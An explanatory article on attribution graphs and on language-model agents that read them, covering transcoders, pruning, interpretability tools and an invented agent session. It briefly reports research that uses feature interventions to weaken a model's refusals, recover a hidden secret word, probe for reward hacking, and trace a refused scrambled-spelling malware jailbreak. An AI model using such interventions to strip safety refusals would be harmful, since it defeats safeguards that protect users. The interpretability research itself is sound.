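# Language-model agents as readers and summarizers of attribution graphs

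## What an attribution graph shows and how people read one

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, internal units of the model and candidate next words. Each arrow between two nodes has a number that estimates the first node's direct effect on the second. These graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by describing the computations inside them. An expert needs an hour or more to read one by hand. Researchers have begun to give this job to other language models, which look up what the internal units respond to, run experiments on them and write an account of the mechanism. Whether such an account is credible depends on what the graph contains and on how a careful human reader uses it.

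### Features and the model that stands in

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers move information between positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

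Many of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a diagram. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers instead look for *features*, which are internal units that become active on a recognisable kind of input, such as Polish surnames. Most are learned directions in the model's activation space.

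*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to connect features into diagrams using a *transcoder*, a substitute for an MLP layer that is trained to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. The transcoder has many more units than the layer, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Each unit is a feature with an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector, multiplied with the incoming residual stream, sets how active the feature is, and the feature then adds its decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the output. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also produces features, but it is trained to reproduce its own input, so it can describe what the model represents at one point but not how the MLP turns its input into its output. To check whether the new training target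 made features harder to understand, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random transcoder features with 50 from a sparse autoencoder and rated them without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

Anthropic's version of the method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), uses a variant called cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the paths in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. But if the original model does amplify the concept step by step, the shorter graph hides this. Attribution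 graphs can also be built without transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's case studies with plain neurons as nodes and reports analogous results.

Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders produces a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model and found that the copy's most likely next token agreed with the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. To get a closer match on a single prompt, they run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns (which positions pass information to which) and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. This *local* replacement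 model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. Because the method guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two models arrive at the output in the same way.

### Building the graph for one prompt

Holding attention and normalisation fixed has a purpose: between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by constants remain. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t then has a simple form:

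A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the linear weight from s to t. This weight is the sum of the contributions from every path between the decoder vector of s and the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and attention heads with their patterns held fixed. In the simplest case, where s and t are features at the same position with no attention head in between, w is the dot product of the two vectors and is the same for every prompt.

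Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Dallas has activation 6 and that its weight to a feature for Texas is 0.5. The edge between them is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the other edges into the Texas feature add up to 1, its total input is 4, and it becomes active if 4 exceeds its threshold. Every feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, which have only outgoing edges, and for the most likely next tokens, which have only incoming edges. The differences that the researchers added back appear as *error nodes*, which affect later nodes but have no incoming edges, and which nobody can interpret. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) published *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes such graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or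 from fewer if those cover 95 per cent of the probability.

The raw result is unreadable. Something like a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. *Pruning* removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix N. The strength of a two-step path is the product of its two edges, and N² holds the sums over all such paths; N³ does the same for three steps. The influence of every node on every other, by paths of any length, is therefore

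B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. From B they calculate each node's influence on the output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. They rank the nodes and keep the top of the list up to 80 per cent of the total influence. A similar pass over the edges keeps 98 per cent. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. One prompt about an acronym came down to 55 nodes, though a threshold of 95 per cent left 236. Since the ranking ignores signs, a node that strongly suppresses the answer counts for as much as one that promotes it.

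### Reading it: from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. In their introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out the state and then its capital within a single pass, much as a person would, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. A reader cannot tell which from the output alone. To find out, the reader has to describe the features, group them, test the groups by experiment and write up the mechanism.

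For every feature in the pruned graph, the interface shows the passages from a large body of text that activated it most, along with the next tokens whose probability it raises or lowers most. Early-layer features are usually easy to describe because they respond to a particular word, such as "Dallas". Many late-layer features are also easy, and researchers label them by the word they promote. For example, a "say Austin" feature makes "Austin" a likelier next token. Middle-layer features are difficult to describe. When Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, they could check each feature against all 10,000 possible sums, and they found that they had misread one. From text passages alone, they had taken it to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the passages, but it was a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few subjects outside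 arithmetic allow that kind of check.

Several features in the Dallas graph relate to Texas, and one of them responds specifically to Texan law and government. Law has no bearing on this prompt, so the reader groups that feature with the others in a *supernode*, a set of features judged to play the same role in the graph, and labels it "Texas". In Hanna and colleagues' version of the example for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the Texas supernode has six features, spread between layers 4 and 20. Readers may group features because they are active on similar texts, affect the output similarly or have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

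The supernodes reduce the Dallas graph to a handful of boxes. "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". "Capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". Direct positive edges also run from Dallas features to Austin features, so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues used *interventions* to test whether its account also holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set groups of features to chosen values in the original model and observed what changed, having fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin", left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they took the California features from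 a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model's answer became "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues got the same result from Gemma-2 2B, where the substitution lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44 to 9 per cent and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer at 30 per cent.

These experiments often make large changes to feature activations. For the Gemma result, the researchers multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. Ameisen and colleagues likewise often had to push features to negative multiples of their activation, because setting them to zero did not change the output much. They suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms only in part. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. Both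 use the same frozen attention patterns and feature vectors, so if the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B. The real test is whether the drop in B then lowers feature C and, in turn, the output. Over 20 prompts, the graph's influence scores had a decent rank correlation (0.72) with the measured effect of removing one feature on the activation of another. When the researchers disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over subsequent layers.

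Researchers write up these findings as *mechanism claims*, statements that particular internal components produce a behaviour in a particular way. For example, the substitution strongly supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas on the way to Austin, but it does not establish the further claim that the model relies mainly on that route and hardly on the shortcut. A large share of the active features on any prompt do something obvious, like registering that the text is about mathematics, and writers usually omit them from published diagrams. The Dallas example is also not typical, as Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

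### What a perfect reading would still miss

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the direct effects are exact under this condition, but they exclude any effect that a feature has on the attention patterns themselves. A graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because certain attention heads find the word that followed "Aunt" the last time, but the graph contains only an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. On a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and did not show how the model picked out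 1945. Ameisen's team found that in many cases this gap made their graphs "essentially useless", and their interventions could not fill it because they also hold attention fixed.

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs and feature descriptions, now offers graphs for one small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, that have separate nodes for attention. These graphs build on work by the research group OpenMOSS and include a redrawn version of the Dallas graph.

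Error nodes are a different kind of gap because the graph marks where they are. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. On ordinary prompts, a reader can often trace a path around the error nodes. In one attempted jailbreak, the user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its source. In a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

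A graph also normally includes only active features, and sometimes the explanation is that a feature was inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, which is part of why the model answers, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen's team found these features by comparing such prompts with others about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

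Finally, a graph covers only one prompt. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program, because it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how the model adds in general. The Dallas graph does not contain California, so the researchers needed the Oakland graph to find it. Comparing graphs across prompts is also awkward, since features that look general often turn out to be narrow. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve.

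### From automatic labels to agents

Description was the first of the four jobs that language models took over, before attribution graphs existed in their present form. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the method in *Automated Interpretability*. An "explainer" model receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then predicts the activations from the description alone, and the description scores higher the closer these predictions are to the true values.

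OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its descriptions of all 307,200 neurons scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and GPT-4 did worse than human describers. The descriptions also covered only the input that makes a neuron active, not what the neuron does in response. Two neurons that are active on full stops would get the same description even if one prepares a capital letter for the next word and the other counts sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the descriptions to two harder tests: whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that mention the supposed concept, and whether changing the neuron affected the model's use of that concept. Even for the most confident descriptions, error rates were high and changing the neuron had little effect on the model's use of the concept.

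Later work made the labels cheaper and, to some extent, better. EleutherAI, a research group, reported that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods, and found the results similar to human descriptions. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, added the tokens that a feature promotes to the evidence, which helps with features like "say Austin". *Circuit Insights* (2025) also uses a feature's connections to other features. Neuronpedia displays machine-written labels beside its graphs, so a language model that reads a graph there starts from another model's descriptions, including any mistakes in them. Ameisen's team sometimes used automatic labels as a starting point but generally found human labels more reliable.

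People kept doing the remaining jobs for longer. In late 2025, Hanna and colleagues still called annotation and the making of supernodes "highly manual", and in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. Attempts to automate this work use either pipelines or agents. A *pipeline* is a fixed sequence of steps in which a language model fills in set parts, such as a feature's label, but does not choose the experiments. Bills and colleagues built one for single neurons, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes another that turns a finished graph into labelled supernodes. An *agent* is a language model that chooses its own tool calls, reads the results and decides what to do next. In 2023, OpenAI said it eventually aimed for something like this, with models that form, test and revise hypotheses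 as an interpretability researcher would.

On the Dallas graph, a pipeline would label the features, sort them into groups and stop. An agent could also notice the direct edges from Dallas to Austin, suppress the Texas supernode to see how far the probability of "Austin" falls, and correct its account based on the result. But it could also choose an experiment whose result the graph already guarantees, and mistake that result for confirmation.

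## Tools that let an agent query and test a graph

An agent's tools limit what it can report about a graph and what it can test. To work on the Dallas graph as a human reader would, the agent has to build and prune the graph, list the nodes with the most influence on the output, and follow the edges into and out of any node. To work out what a node represents, it needs the texts that activate its feature and the tokens that the feature promotes. To test its account, it has to set features to chosen values and run prompts other than the original one. The circuit-tracer library and the Neuronpedia website both offer these operations to programs, in addition to a visual interface for people.

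### What circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia provide

Circuit-tracer, by Hanna and colleagues, builds a graph with one Python call that takes a model and a prompt. The call returns a matrix of every node's direct effect on every other node, so an agent can find a node's strongest inputs by sorting the effects on that node. The caller can also trace back from the difference between two possible outputs. An agent could use this to find what favours "Austin" over "Houston", because features that raise both equally cancel out.

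An intervention in circuit-tracer specifies a layer, a position in the prompt, a feature's index and the feature's new value. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The call returns new scores for the next token and new feature activations, so the agent can check whether the intermediate steps changed as they should if its account is right. It can intervene on any prompt, even one without a graph. The change can also stay in place while the model writes a longer text. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which the model normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they held the features for Spanish at −2 times their usual value throughout, the model continued in English.

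The caller also decides how far a change spreads. By default, later features respond to it. A more restricted mode holds a chosen range of layers at their original values, apart from the direct contribution of the change. A third mode measures only direct effects, which makes it a poor test of a graph because the graph's edges are themselves direct effects computed under much the same conditions.

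Neuronpedia offers all its functions through a web API, so an agent can use them without its own GPU. It stores each graph as a structured text file in the format described in its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. Each node has a layer, position, type and label, and often an activation and an influence score. Each link has a source, target and weight. Feature details are in a separate file, which holds example texts with the feature's activation on every token, grouped by how strongly the feature responds, and usually the tokens it promotes and suppresses most.

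For new prompts, Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* has a call that returns the most active features at each token and another that steers the model, pushing its activations along a feature's direction while it generates text. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, the steering call returns both the normal and the steered text, so the agent always has a comparison. Steering differs from an intervention in circuit-tracer because, in the documented example, the call adds a feature's vector to the activations at a chosen strength, whereas circuit-tracer sets the feature's activation to a chosen value. An agent that steers against a "Texas" feature has pushed the model away from Texas by some amount, and it would be wrong to report that the agent had switched the feature off.

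These tools work on open models. Hanna and colleagues' documentation for the library now lists transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia also displays the graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but an outside agent can only read those graphs, because intervening on the features requires access to the model.

### Why the agent asks for pieces of the graph

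An agent could in principle receive the entire graph as text. Suppose that pruning leaves 585 nodes. Effects run only forwards through the model, so each pair of nodes can have at most one edge, and the graph can have up to

585 × 584 / 2 = 170,820

edges. Most pairs have no edge, or only one that pruning removes, but the remainder can still be very large. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that compares how the model handles names in English and Arabic, includes a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". It has 1,305 nodes and 54,984 links, about 6 per cent of the possible pairs. In Neuronpedia's format, every link spells out two node names and a weight with many decimal places. If a link takes 20 tokens, which is probably an underestimate, the links alone come to about 1.1 million tokens, and the agent has not yet read a single example text.

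A question about the role of Texas concerns only a few dozen of the graph's links. If the agent requests the ten strongest inputs to "say Austin", it gets ten short lines and can choose where to look next. However, the agent never sees the whole graph at once. It will find a cluster of nodes in an unexpected place only if one of its queries leads there, whereas a person looking at the diagram may notice the cluster without searching for it.

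### Connectors for agents

Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced the library and presented its web interface as a way to explore graphs interactively. By August 2026, developers were writing for agents as well as people. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) released the software that runs Neuronpedia's circuit tracing and steering "for you (and your agents)".

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server sends a language model a list of functions it can call by name. NeuronScope is an MCP server for interpretability that works with attention heads and neurons, not attribution graphs. According to *NeuronScope MCP Server*, its listing in Glama's server directory, it can rank the heads and neurons behind a predicted token, or set one component to zero and report how the prediction changes. It also sketches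 a circuit by removing components one at a time and ranking the effects. This sketch can mislead an agent, because if two components can each do the same job, removing either one alone will have little effect and both will rank low.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, released a more general tool after several months of using agents in its own research. It is an MCP package that gives an agent a Jupyter notebook, where it can write and run code in small steps. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* calls this the most important tool the company has found for experiments by agents. In a notebook, an agent can load circuit-tracer and write whatever query it needs, but it can also make mistakes that a fixed set of tools would prevent. If it miscounts the tokens in a prompt and intervenes at position 8 instead of 9, the code will still return a result, but for the wrong token.

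An agent that can run terminal commands may not need an MCP server. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) present InterpKit, a community project that reduces common experiments to one-line commands. Their crowdsourced directory of interpretability resources also accepts "agent skills", written instructions that prepare an agent for a certain kind of task.

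### An invented session on the Dallas graph

All numbers in the illustrative session below are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model connects Dallas to Austin through Texas or by associating the two cities directly.

| Step | What the agent does | Result | Its hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds the graph and prunes it | 585 nodes; "Austin" has a probability of 40% | None yet |
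| 2 | Lists the ten most influential nodes | Features for "Dallas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", but none for Texas | A direct association |
| 3 | Lists the strongest edges into "say Austin" | A direct edge of 2.1 from "Dallas"; six edges that add up to 5.4 from middle-layer features with vague labels such as "legal terms" | Perhaps a second route through the six features |
| 4 | Fetches the texts and promoted tokens for the six features | All six respond to passages about Texas; the "legal terms" feature responds to Texan law only | Dallas → Texas → Austin, plus a shortcut |
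| 5 | Runs the prompt with Houston, then with Oakland, in place of Dallas | The six features are active for Houston and inactive for Oakland | The same, with more confidence in the label "Texas" |
| 6 | Sets the "Dallas" features to zero | The Texas features weaken; "Austin" falls from 40% to 12% | Dallas matters, by either route |
| 7 | Repeats step 6 but holds the Texas features at their original values | "Austin" falls from 40% to 33% | Mostly by way of Texas |

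The list in step 2 misled the agent because the influence of Texas was spread over six features, none strong enough for the top ten. The Texas features weakened in step 6, but this is little evidence for the route through Texas. The graph's edges from "Dallas" to those features made this result almost certain, even if the model relied mainly on the shortcut.

Step 7 separates the two routes by holding the Texas features in place, so that removing Dallas can affect the answer only through other paths. The probability of "Austin" then drops by 7 percentage points instead of 28, which suggests that the shortcut accounts for about a quarter of the effect. This figure is rough because probabilities do not divide neatly between paths, and because the agent may have missed a seventh Texas feature, in which case some of the effect it attributes to the shortcut passes through Texas.

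### Circuit Oracle

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system built for sessions of this kind. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether spurious features are responsible for a prediction. Several agents then look for the answer by multi-hop traversal, following a series of edges from node to node.

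The system uses off-the-shelf language models that need no extra training. For each type of task, it has a *skill*, which pairs a written prompt with tools for that task, such as one that steers transcoder features. To add a task, a researcher writes a new prompt and supplies any tools it requires. This makes the system easy to extend, but part of its competence comes from the person who wrote the skill. Someone who writes a prompt telling the agents to look at the tokens promoted by late-layer features has already solved part of the problem.

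Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: finding spurious features in the circuits of probes, recovering a word that a model had learned not to reveal, and using interventions to weaken a model's refusals. On all three, they report results comparable to or better than those of task-specific baselines that do not use the graph. Their abstract doesn't give scores or name the baselines, so readers can't estimate from it how large any advantage is.

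The first task concerns a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from a model's activations. Researchers can build an attribution graph that traces back from a probe's score instead of from the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) did this for several concepts. In the toxicity graphs, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal, which suggests that the probe responds largely to particular words. For film reviews, the features in the graph only partly recovered the direction that the probe used. The paper suggests that this is because judging a review depends on whole sentences, including their metaphors and negations. An agent is therefore more likely to identify a probe that relies on a few particular words than one that uses evidence spread across a sentence.

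A correct answer in this task describes the probe but not necessarily the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that matter to both a probe and the model's output with features that matter only to the probe. In all three examples shown, removing the probe-only features left the model's output unchanged. The paper also examined a probe for reward hacking in code, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Removing features changed the probe's predictions when it used activations rebuilt from those features, but hardly changed them when it used the original activations. The features had missed most of the signal the probe used, so an agent could describe them accurately and still be wrong about the probe.

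For the second task, researchers fine-tune a model to play a version of Taboo, in which it must not reveal a certain word. How hard the word is to find depends on the prompt. *When activation oracles learn not to read* distinguishes several situations, including a direct request for the word, a prompt that makes the model produce uninformative text, and a request on an unrelated topic. A cooperative model may drop hints when someone asks about the word, and another language model might guess it from those hints without examining the first model's internals. The unrelated and uninformative prompts are therefore a stronger test of whether the graph helps.

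The post is about *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They are an obvious competitor to a graph reader. In the post, an oracle trained on top of a model with a secret word rarely recovered that model's word, so whether a graph reader beats an activation oracle may depend on the oracle's training.

An agent can recover the secret word without reading much of the graph. If one strong feature promotes the word, the agent can find it among that feature's promoted tokens without following any edges. The task shows whether agents can extract information from a graph, but it gives only weak evidence that they can explain a mechanism. In the refusal task, a successful intervention shows that the chosen features affect the behaviour, but a large enough change can disrupt a behaviour for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's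 explanation.

The comparison with baselines also does not show how much the graph contributed. Several agents that make many calls and revise their answers have advantages over a simple method, whatever data they look at. A more revealing experiment would give the same agents the same features and number of calls, but with the edges removed or shuffled. If they did as well as before, the feature descriptions or the repeated calls and revisions would explain their performance. "Comparable" accuracy is also weak evidence that the graph helps, since methods without one were about as accurate.

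The approach has a fair practical argument in its favour: if one system, without any training, matches methods built separately for each task, it could save a lot of work even where it is no more accurate. Three tasks, each with its own skill, are not much evidence for Tan and colleagues' stronger claim that the system is "general-purpose".

### Labels or raw examples

Tool designers influence an agent's conclusions by deciding, among other things, whether it sees a ready-made label for each feature or the texts behind the label. In Neuronpedia's file format, every node must have a label, but the example texts are in separate files, so an agent that reads only the graph file has to rely on the labels. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* likewise has its language model form supernodes from feature descriptions.

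Labels save much reading, but they can hide important distinctions between features. When Neuronpedia's staff applied their existing labelling methods to a model trained only on Python code, they got descriptions such as "snippets of code", which is true of everything the model processes. Lin and colleagues wrote a new method for code that produced labels like "for loop and its iterable". An agent with the old labels could not have told most of the features apart. Labels can also be wrong, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that researchers often do not check them by intervention.

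Raw examples are also biased if the tool returns only the texts that activate a feature most. A feature may respond strongly to Texan law and more weakly to Texas in general, but the top ten passages would cover only the law. Neuronpedia groups its examples by activation strength, so a tool can include weaker ones too. Including them uses more tokens but lets the agent see how broad the feature is.

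In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes several competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. For the feature labelled "legal terms" in the invented session, such an agent might try a sentence about Californian law and another about Texan oil. Testing these sentences would do more to show which explanation is right than reading more passages from the same corpus.

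### Lists that stop at ten

Every tool shortens its results, and an agent may mistake a shortened list for a complete one. When circuit-tracer builds a graph from the command line, it includes at most 7,500 features by default, and pruning then removes more. A query for the "top ten" leaves out still more, and the agent in the invented session drew the wrong conclusion from those ten results. That mistake would have been less likely if the tool had also reported how many nodes it left out and what share of the total influence they held.

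The order of the list matters as much as its length. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated how a model detects that researchers have steered its activations towards a concept. It ranked transcoder features by their direct effect on the answer "Yes". The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no measurable causal effect on detection. Removing them barely changed how often the model detected the steering, and copying their activations into unsteered runs produced almost no detections.

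But when the researchers removed fewer than 200 features whose direct effect on "Yes" was *negative*, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. An agent whose tool listed only the strongest positive contributors would have examined only the wrong features. The influence score that circuit-tracer uses for pruning would reduce this problem, since it ignores signs and includes indirect paths. But the score is still an estimate from the graph, so the agent would have to intervene to find out which listed features matter.

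### Limits on experiments

Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, which is plenty for a person. An agent testing six Texas features separately, each at five strengths on ten prompts, would need 300 requests and more than an hour. If it has less time, it will test fewer combinations and may stop at the first one that supports its hypothesis. The agent can avoid the limit by running circuit-tracer itself, for which Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of graphics memory with Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 for larger models.

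The intervention strengths a tool permits also affect what an agent concludes. If a tool can only set features to zero, the agent may see little change and decide that they are unimportant, although researchers have often needed negative values to get a clear effect. If the tool allows any value, the agent can keep increasing the strength until something happens. A useful control is to apply a change of the same size to unrelated features. If "Austin" falls just as far, the fall does not support a claim about Texas. A designer can make the tool require this control so that it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

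### Logs that a person can replay

To check an agent's account, a person must be able to repeat its experiments with the same prompt, transcoder set and pruning settings. The library's documentation lists three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2 2B: one per-layer set and two cross-layer sets with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features. Each set gives a different graph for the same prompt. Pruning settings also vary. The worked example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues keeps 95 per cent of the influence carried by edges, while the command line keeps 98 per cent by default. Neuronpedia's file format has fields for recording the transcoder set and pruning settings, but they are optional.

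The software version also matters, because the package installed under the name circuit-tracer comes from a different code repository than the one Hanna and colleagues name in their paper.

The web address of an annotated graph contains the chosen nodes and the supernodes, so a person can open the link to inspect the agent's grouping. The graph file has no field for interventions, so the agent has to record each one separately, with the prompt, the features, their new values and the result. For steered text, it also has to record the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

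Lin and colleagues describe a community project that tries to standardise such records. A coding agent replicates an interpretability paper on another model and submits its results for review. They would also like the project to produce code or notebooks so that others can quickly rerun the work.

Replaying a call confirms its result but does not explain why the agent chose that call. This is a reason to keep the complete log, not only the steps in the final account. If an agent tries 20 intervention strengths and one of them turns "Austin" into "Sacramento", the successful run will replay perfectly, but a reader needs to see the other 19 to judge how strong the evidence is.

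## Naming groups of features by their gradient effects

In the session on the Dallas graph, the agent spent several steps finding out what individual nodes represented and which of them belonged together. *ADAG*, short for "Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs" (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a pipeline that does this without an agent. The pipeline traces a graph for each prompt in a set, sorts the features into supernodes and labels each supernode. It sorts the features using gradients, which measure how much one number in the model would change if another changed slightly. It uses language models only after sorting, to write and score the labels.

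### Tracing the neurons

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the graphs' nodes are its MLP neurons. Using neurons removes the need for transcoders, and there are no error nodes because nothing replaces the model's own layers. The same four researchers had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour. On a test of subject–verb agreement, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb form when the researchers set all but about 200 neurons to their average values.

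But their graph for the Dallas prompt still had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 that had "particularly meaningful descriptions" and sorted them into groups by hand, a step that ADAG automates.

Tracing starts from the sum of the model's scores for its five most likely next tokens. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient of that sum with respect to every neuron. A neuron's attribution score is its gradient multiplied by its activation, and the neuron stays in the graph if this score is at least 0.5 per cent of the sum. As with transcoder graphs, the calculation holds attention patterns and other nonlinear steps constant at their values for the prompt.

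Llama's neurons need one further correction because each multiplies two numbers, a and b. The gradient of ab with respect to a is b, so value times gradient credits a with the whole product, and does the same for b. The method halves both credits so that they add up to ab. The scores then account for the output exactly, but only in the version of the model with the frozen steps. An intervention on the original model can therefore have a different effect from the one the score suggests.

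### The attribution profile

Human readers usually judge a feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues object that both kinds of evidence focus on the position where the feature is active. They sampled 128 random neurons from each layer and collected the 20 passages of web text that most activated each one. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect the output far from where they are active. The neuron in the lowest layer that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

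An *attribution profile* therefore records where a neuron's activation came from in the whole prompt and what it did to the output. It consists of two lists of numbers. The first, the *input attribution*, has one entry for each token i in the prompt:

Attr(i) = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

Here x(i) is the vector with which the model represents token i at the start, m is the neuron's activation, and the dot stands for the dot product. The second list, the *output contribution*, has one entry for each candidate next token j, whose score is y(j):

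Contrib(j) = m × ∂y(j)/∂m

A hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 4 on the Dallas prompt, with input attributions of 3 for "Dallas", 0.8 for "state" and 0.2 for "capital". If raising its activation by 1 would raise the score of "Austin" by 0.3, its output contribution to "Austin" is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. It might also contribute 0.9 to "Texas" and −0.1 to "Dallas". A reader could tell from these numbers that the neuron responds mainly to the city's name and raises the scores of both the state and its capital.

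A profile describes what a neuron does on the chosen prompts, not in general. This helps with neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns, for which *NeuronScope* (2026) notes that a single description tends to be vague. If a neuron responds to Texas and also to some feature of computer code, questions about state capitals will bring out only the response to Texas, but a label based on those questions may be wrong on other text. The profiles also leave out the marker for the beginning of the text, which receives most of the attribution in later layers, so for a late neuron they divide up only the minority of attribution that goes to actual words.

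### From profiles to groups

To compare two neurons on one prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine between their input attributions and the cosine between their output contributions. A cosine of 1 means that two lists are proportional, 0 means that they have nothing in common, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. ADAG replaces negative cosines with 0 and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, p and q:

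similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

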